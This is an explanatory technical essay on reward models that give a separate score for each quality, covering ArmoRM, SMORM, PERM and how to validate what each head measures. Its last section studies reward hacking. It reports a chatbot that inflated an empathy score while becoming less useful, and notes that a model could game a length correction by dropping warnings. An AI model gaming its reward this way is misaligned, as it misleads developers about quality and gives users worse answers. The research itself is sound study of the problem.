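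A few hundred such pairs, with separate judgments of each quality, are enough to start a multitrait-multimethod matrix in which the feature score is one of the methods. If the score for "reassurance" correlates more strongly with people's marks for length than with their marks for reassurance, the name is wrong. Researchers can then use controlled pairs to test whether a correctly named quality affects the choice. For the sustainability feature, they could add the same environmental advice to answers where the user had asked for it and to answers where the user hadn't, then have people compare each edited answer with its original.

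## Training a reward model with a score for each quality

A developer with validated marks for accuracy, completeness and warmth can train a reward model that has a head for each quality and combines the heads' scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe a well-known example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted people to be able to see how much each quality contributed to a score. If 60% of an answer's score came from its length, for instance, a developer could see that and change it.

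### How ArmoRM scores a response

ArmoRM is built on a Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. The team removed that model's final layer, which left a representation $\phi(x, y)$ of each prompt $x$ and response $y$, and attached 19 heads. Each head computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

The heads learned from ratings in eight datasets. In HelpSteer, the forerunner of HelpSteer2, people supplied marks for five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied marks for truthfulness, honesty and three others. The remaining datasets covered safety, overall quality and aspects of computer code such as readability. The team rescaled every mark $m_k$ to lie between 0 and 1, then chose the weights that minimise the squared error:

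$$\sum_k (s_k - m_k)^2$$

No response has all 19 scores, so the sum for each response includes only the scores it has. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so fitting the heads took little enough computation to run on an ordinary processor.

A second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and gives each head a weight $g_k(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a harmful answer, for example, and for little in a mathematics problem. The final score is

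$$R = \sum_k g_k(x)\, s'_k$$

where $s'_k$ is the head's score after a correction for length. The team trained the gate on about a million choices from ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry model with an extra scaling factor $\beta$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}$$

Without $\beta$, the differences between scores would be too small to produce confident predictions.

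For any one prompt, the gate's weights are fixed, so the final score is a single weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Dividing this sum into 19 named parts lets a person inspect each part, but it adds no information. If the frozen representation contains nothing about whether a dosing interval is right, no head can measure it.

### ArmoRM's results and newer reward models

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. It gained 11.7 points on difficult chat and 10.9 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. A 340-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored slightly higher, at 89.3.

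The team added the heads, the gate and new training data at the same time and didn't test them separately. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs of mathematical solutions, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning. A gate that mixes 19 unnamed directions would be a useful control, since even random heads did fairly well in Luo and colleagues' experiments with principal components.

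Newer models have left these results behind. *RightDiff* (2026) explains that RM-Bench tests two weaknesses that RewardBench seldom exposes, which are missing a subtle error and falling for a polished style. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse answer has the more polished style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for 14 reward models, including these:

| Reward model | Type | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Average |
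|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Several scores | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron, 340B | Several scores | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27B | One score | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | One score | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

Among the older models, the two with several scores favored polished style less than the Skywork model did, but they were barely better than guessing. The best model in the table has a single score and was trained on 40 million pairs. So a reward model can favor substance over style without named heads, if it is trained on enough good preference judgments.

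*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. A version of the paper titled *RewardEval* reports that models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that a slightly weaker 8-billion-parameter version of the single-score Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 84.1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 tested systems, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated. These benchmarks all test which response a model ranks first, so a model with 19 heads could do well on them even if every head measured the same thing.

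### Correcting for length

Most of ArmoRM's heads gave higher scores to more verbose answers. The gate couldn't cancel this out because its weights can't be negative. The team therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each of the other scores:

$$s'_k = s_k - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verb}}$$

ArmoRM sets $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. If the original score and the verbosity score are standardised and have a correlation of 0.7, the covariance between the corrected score and verbosity is $0.7 - \lambda_k$, so $\lambda_k$ must be 0.7. The corrected score then has a variance of $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, so the correction removes 49% of the variance. ArmoRM uses rank correlation, so its values of $\lambda_k$ may differ slightly from those given by this formula.

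Whether that 49% was bias depends on why the scores were correlated. Suppose a completeness head were perfect, and complete answers tended to be longer. After the correction, its score would have a correlation with true completeness of only 0.71 (the square root of 0.51).

The effect on a single answer can be worse. Suppose the developer adds the missing warning to response B in the missed-dose pair and, in a separate version, adds an empty sentence of the same length. These invented figures give the changes in standard deviations:

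| Edit to response B | Verbosity score | Completeness score | Corrected, λ = 0.7 | Corrected, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the warning | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.06 | +0.3 |
| Add an empty sentence | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.36 | 0.0 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.7, adding a useful warning lowers the answer's score. The value of 0.25 comes from the empty sentence, which raised completeness by 0.2 and verbosity by 0.8 (0.2/0.8 = 0.25). Using this value removes the reward for padding and keeps most of the credit for the warning. The corrected score would still correlate with verbosity at 0.53 across ordinary answers, but we should expect a correlation if longer answers tend to cover more.

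A developer who uses the correction should therefore estimate $\lambda$ from controlled pairs like these. She should also check the value on her own prompts, because one that removes the correlation in UltraFeedback may correct too much or too little in medical answers.

### Training on choices and ratings together

Ratings of separate qualities are scarcer than choices, so reward models that learn only from ratings often predict choices poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one language model on both. Their method, SMORM, has one head for choices, with score $r$, and another set of heads for ratings, with scores $s_k$. If A is the preferred response, training minimises

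$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} + \sum_k (s_k - m_k)^2$$

with each term averaged over its own dataset. The two datasets needn't share any prompts or responses.

Unlike ArmoRM, SMORM doesn't freeze the language model, so both kinds of data change the representation that all the heads share. For example, the representation has to encode something about accuracy for a head to predict accuracy marks from it, and the choice head can then use that information. But the choice head still learns from the original choices, so if raters favoured warm answers over accurate ones, a better representation would help it learn that preference too.

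Zhang and colleagues prove that after full training, the average rating score $\bar{s}$ of every response satisfies

$$\bar{s} \geq c\,r - \varepsilon$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants and $c$ is not negative. A response with a high choice score therefore can't have an average rating score below a certain level. The theorem assumes that the numbers in the representation are bounded and that both datasets vary in every direction of the representation. It also assumes that chosen responses have rating scores at least as high as rejected ones, when the scores are added up and averaged over all pairs.

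The missed-dose pair would meet that last condition. Response A scores one point lower on accuracy but one point higher on completeness and two points higher on warmth, so its total is higher. The theorem's guarantee covers only the average of the scores, which can stay high while accuracy falls. Any two weighted sums of bounded numbers satisfy an inequality of this form if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so the guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

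According to a second theorem, joint training makes both sets of scores more precise in large samples. The proof depends on the assumption that one ideal representation suits both tasks. That is plausible if the ratings and choices reflect the same qualities, but less so if the ratings mostly reflect the halo effect.

The experiments compared SMORM's rating heads with heads trained on the ratings alone:

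| Language model and data | RewardBench, ratings only | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings only | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 choices and UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 choices and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 choices and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 choices and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

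The joint models won every comparison, but they also learned from 40,000 or 400,000 extra choices, so the table doesn't show how much of their advantage came from joint training and how much came from more data. The joint models did worse in two of the four cases on RewardBench's difficult chat category.

Ratings also helped the choice head. With Gemma 2B, its RewardBench score rose from 68.2 to 72.8 in the larger experiment and from 64.2 to 71.0 in the smaller one. The best rival methods, which used only choices, reached 71.5 and 69.5. Even with ratings, the choice head got fewer than half of the difficult chat pairs right.

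An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on RewardBench's four main categories, using about a sixteenth as much data. A developer with a modest budget for ratings can reasonably try joint training, particularly if she already has many preference judgments.

### Whether a head measures what its name says

A head can fail even when the marks it learned from were perfect. In the earlier example, the marks for empathy and accuracy had a correlation of 0.7, and the reward model could recognise sympathetic wording but couldn't check medical facts. If the developer adds a head for accuracy, its best prediction is 0.7 times the empathy score. The two heads' scores would then have a correlation of 1, and adding a sentence of sympathy to a response would raise both. The accuracy head would still explain 49% of the variation in accuracy marks, so its results on held-out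 responses might look respectable.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark, MRMBench, to test what reward models represent. They freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier to predict a label for one quality from the model's representation. The six tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with about 1,000 test responses each. The easy version has two labels for each quality, and the hard version has three.

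The best reward model averaged 80.6% on the easy version of MRMBench, and no model did well on every quality. ArmoRM averaged 76.6%. On the hard version, all six of its scores were identical to those of the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. This makes sense because the two models share a frozen representation, and the classifiers bypass ArmoRM's heads. MRMBench can therefore test whether a representation contains information about correctness, but not whether a head named "correctness" measures it.

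Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look. In the training data for the easy version, 87% of responses have the same label for complexity and 75% have the same label for verbosity. Two unrelated small models both scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, 71.7% on helpfulness, 74.5% on correctness and 82.2% on verbosity, as would happen if the classifiers always gave the most common label. If so, ArmoRM's 69.8% on correctness is lower than the score from giving every response the same label. The correctness labels also mix in completeness, as HelpSteer2's do.

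Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a chatbot. For every quality, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the chatbot's win rate on that quality. MRMBench's average predicted the chatbots' overall win rates better than RewardBench did, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.34. But reward models with more training data probably improved on every quality at once. Testing discriminant validity would mean checking whether the correctness classifier predicts a chatbot's correctness better than its verbosity, but Huo and colleagues report correlations only between matching qualities.

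Nadaf (2026) used software called *reward-lens* to look for conflicts between qualities inside two reward models, ArmoRM and a single-score Skywork model. He found a direction in each model's representation for each of four qualities: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. He then calculated the cosine between each pair of directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they oppose each other. The cosines ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 for ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 for the Skywork model. Neither model had a conflict, which would have required a cosine below −0.3.

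Two of the qualities have almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.954, so the absence of conflict doesn't show that their scores would be separate. Nadaf derived these directions from pairs of responses, and they aren't the directions of ArmoRM's 19 heads. Even two heads with a cosine of 0 can give strongly correlated scores. If one head uses only the first number in the representation and the other uses only the second, their scores have a correlation of 0.9 if the two numbers do.

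Nadaf also found that the parts of the network contributing most to the reward differed more between qualities in ArmoRM than in the Skywork model. He attributes this to ArmoRM's multi-objective design, but training the heads can't have created specialised parts in the layers below them, because those layers came from a single-score model and stayed frozen. His main result is another reason for caution, since the size of a part's contribution in ArmoRM had almost no correlation (−0.03 on average) with the effect of swapping that part's activity between a good and a bad response.

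ArmoRM has separate heads for similar qualities rated by different judges, so a developer could use them to build a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. One helpfulness head was trained on people's ratings and another on GPT-4's, and HelpSteer's correctness roughly corresponds to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The developer could score a few hundred medical answers with these four heads and compare the six correlations. If the correctness head correlated more strongly with the human-trained helpfulness head than with the truthfulness head, it would fail one of Campbell and Fiske's tests.

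Passing would be weak evidence, because all four heads use the same representation and errors in it can affect them all. A pharmacist's marks would provide a more independent method. The developer could also apply the three edits to the missed-dose answers and see which heads' scores change with each edit.

### Who sets the weights

The simplest way to combine scores is to use the same weights for every prompt. If SMORM averages its heads for HelpSteer2's five qualities, it gives verbosity and complexity as much weight as correctness, so it rewards longer and more complex answers. The qualities also wouldn't have equal influence, because HelpSteer2's coherence ratings hardly vary, and a coherence head with a fifth of the weight would seldom decide which answer scores higher.

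Fixed weights also make it hard to see when a lead on one quality will outweigh a failure on another. With equal weights, response A's leads on completeness and warmth easily outweigh its wrong interval. If completeness and warmth split the remaining weight equally, accuracy needs more than 60% of the weight for response B to win. If A led by four points on warmth instead of two, accuracy would need more than 71%. When an answer contains a dangerous error, it is safer to reject it before comparing the others.

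ArmoRM's gate can give accuracy more weight in medical questions, but it learned its weights from people's choices. If raters picked warm answers to medical questions, the gate will have learned to favour whichever heads respond to warmth. The weights can also be hard to interpret. In an example from ArmoRM's model card, published by RLHFlow, a user asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the largest weight, 0.199, goes to code complexity. The next largest in magnitude are verbosity, at −0.109 after the length correction, and instruction following, at 0.079.

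The code-complexity head learned only from answers to programming questions, so if it helps predict choices between lists of synonyms, it must be responding to something other than code complexity. A developer who took its name literally would misunderstand why one list was preferred. Weights on highly correlated heads are also imprecise, as in a regression, so a large weight doesn't show that the quality mattered.

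A gate may not be needed for good benchmark results. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of head on ArmoRM's ratings, with the same frozen base model, and averaged the 19 scores instead of using a gate. They report results as good as ArmoRM's or better across five benchmarks, although the new head may have made up for the loss of the gate. Their head can also predict several likely scores for one response. If half the raters give an answer 5 for warmth and half give it 1, an ordinary head trained on those ratings will predict 3, which no rater gave.

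Users could also set the weights themselves. RLHFlow notes that ArmoRM grew out of earlier work on controlling language models for diverse user preferences. Users could then choose their own trade-offs, but they would still have to trust that each score measures the quality it is named after. If the accuracy head is a copy of the empathy head, a patient who increases the weight on "accuracy" will get more sympathy. She also can't see what she is giving up when she asks for more warmth, so a developer should let users adjust tone but keep a minimum standard for accuracy.

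### Using rubric scores as rewards for empathy

A developer can also skip the trained heads and use an LLM judge's rubric scores directly as rewards. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *PERM* to make a chatbot more empathetic. Their rubrics follow the Empathy Cycle, a psychological theory from 1981 that divides empathy into understanding someone's state, expressing that understanding, and that person's sense of being understood.

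The chatbot first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores the analysis for understanding ($r_{\text{res}}$), the reply for expression ($r_{\text{exp}}$), and the reply again for how the user would probably receive it ($r_{\text{rec}}$). A fourth score, $r_{\text{q}}$, covers general quality, including clarity, concision, factual accuracy and the absence of flattery. With every score between 0 and 1, the reward is

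$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} + 0.5\,(r_{\text{q}} - 1)$$

The first term is the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Applied to invented scores for the missed-dose answers, it reverses the result of an ordinary average:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Warmth | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
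| Response A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Response B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

PERM trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 conversations. On EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence scored by LLM judges, the model's overall score rose from 60.1 to 66.6. Training with Skywork-Reward-V2's single score raised it only to 62.3. Removing the score for understanding lowered the result by 4.3 points, while removing the one for expression lowered it by 0.4. Expression may have little effect on the test result, or the score for how the user receives the reply may already cover it, since the same judge reads the same text for both.

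In a study, 68 people compared PERM's replies with those of the chatbot trained on the single score. They found PERM's replies more empathetic 66.7% of the time on the EQ-Bench3 scenarios (with a margin of 9.7 points). The figure was 50.0% for ordinary emotional conversations, so PERM had no advantage. The rubrics seem to help most in complicated social situations.

None of these tests measures factual accuracy. Accuracy is only one part of the fourth rubric, so a reply with a wrong dose could lose a little of its score for the error and regain it by being clear and concise. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a model lost some factual recall after training that mainly rewarded empathy. A developer of a medical chatbot would need to score accuracy separately and have someone other than the judge check it.

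Rubric systems are competitive at picking the better response, but they haven't overtaken the best single-score models. *Skill-RM* compares two of them with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model:

| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, one score, 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Auto-Rubric, 32B | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| OpenRubrics, 8B | 67.3 | 80.6 | 44.4 |

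Rubric judges also cost more to run because they write out their reasoning. But a developer can read and change their criteria without collecting new labels.

### Whether separate scores make reward hacking harder

Reward hacking occurs when a chatbot raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Separate scores could make this harder because an answer has to do well on several of them. How much they help depends on whether the heads that produce the scores make the same mistakes. If five heads have independent errors of equal size, the variance of the error in their average is a fifth of a single head's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 84% of a single head's, so the extra heads offer little protection.

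Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a chatbot with reinforcement learning, and separately by generating up to 405 answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. They used another reward model, with 7 billion parameters, to evaluate the results. When they trained the chatbot with a single-score model, the reward from that model kept rising, but the evaluation score rose slowly and then fell. When they used SMORM instead, both rose throughout training.

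SMORM's choice head worked about as well alone as it did when averaged with the rating heads, so the benefit seems to have come from training on ratings, which changed the shared representation, rather than from having several scores to satisfy. With the smaller language model and unfamiliar prompts, averaging two separately trained models beat two other methods for preventing reward hacking, but it did worse than the single-score model alone when the team selected the best of many answers. With the larger language model, the single-score model showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts, so there was less hacking to prevent.

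The referee was also trained on overall preference judgments. If it had the raters' bias toward confident or sympathetic answers, it would have failed to detect a loss of accuracy.

PERM's experiments show that a chatbot can learn to raise a score without giving better answers. Without the penalty for low general quality, the chatbot's warmth score rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5 and its overall score from 66.6 to 64.9. The chatbot had apparently learned to display more empathy in ways that made it less useful. Adding a fourth score limited these declines. ArmoRM's length correction creates a similar risk, because a chatbot can raise its reward by writing answers that the verbosity head scores as short, even if they leave out a warning.

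Huo and colleagues instead used their six labelled qualities to filter answers during training. They discarded any answer whose representation was far from the typical examples of all six, reasoning that its reward was probably unreliable. This raised the chatbot's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of answers at random lowered it to 54.3%. The filter may have helped simply by removing unusual answers, but the result suggests that separate measurements can be useful without giving the chatbot another score to maximise.

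Researchers could test whether separate scores prevent hacking or redirect it by training two copies of the same chatbot using the same data, one against an overall score and the other against several named scores. At intervals, pharmacists would check the answers for accuracy, and other people would rate them for warmth. If accuracy fell while the accuracy head's score rose, the chatbot would be exploiting that head.
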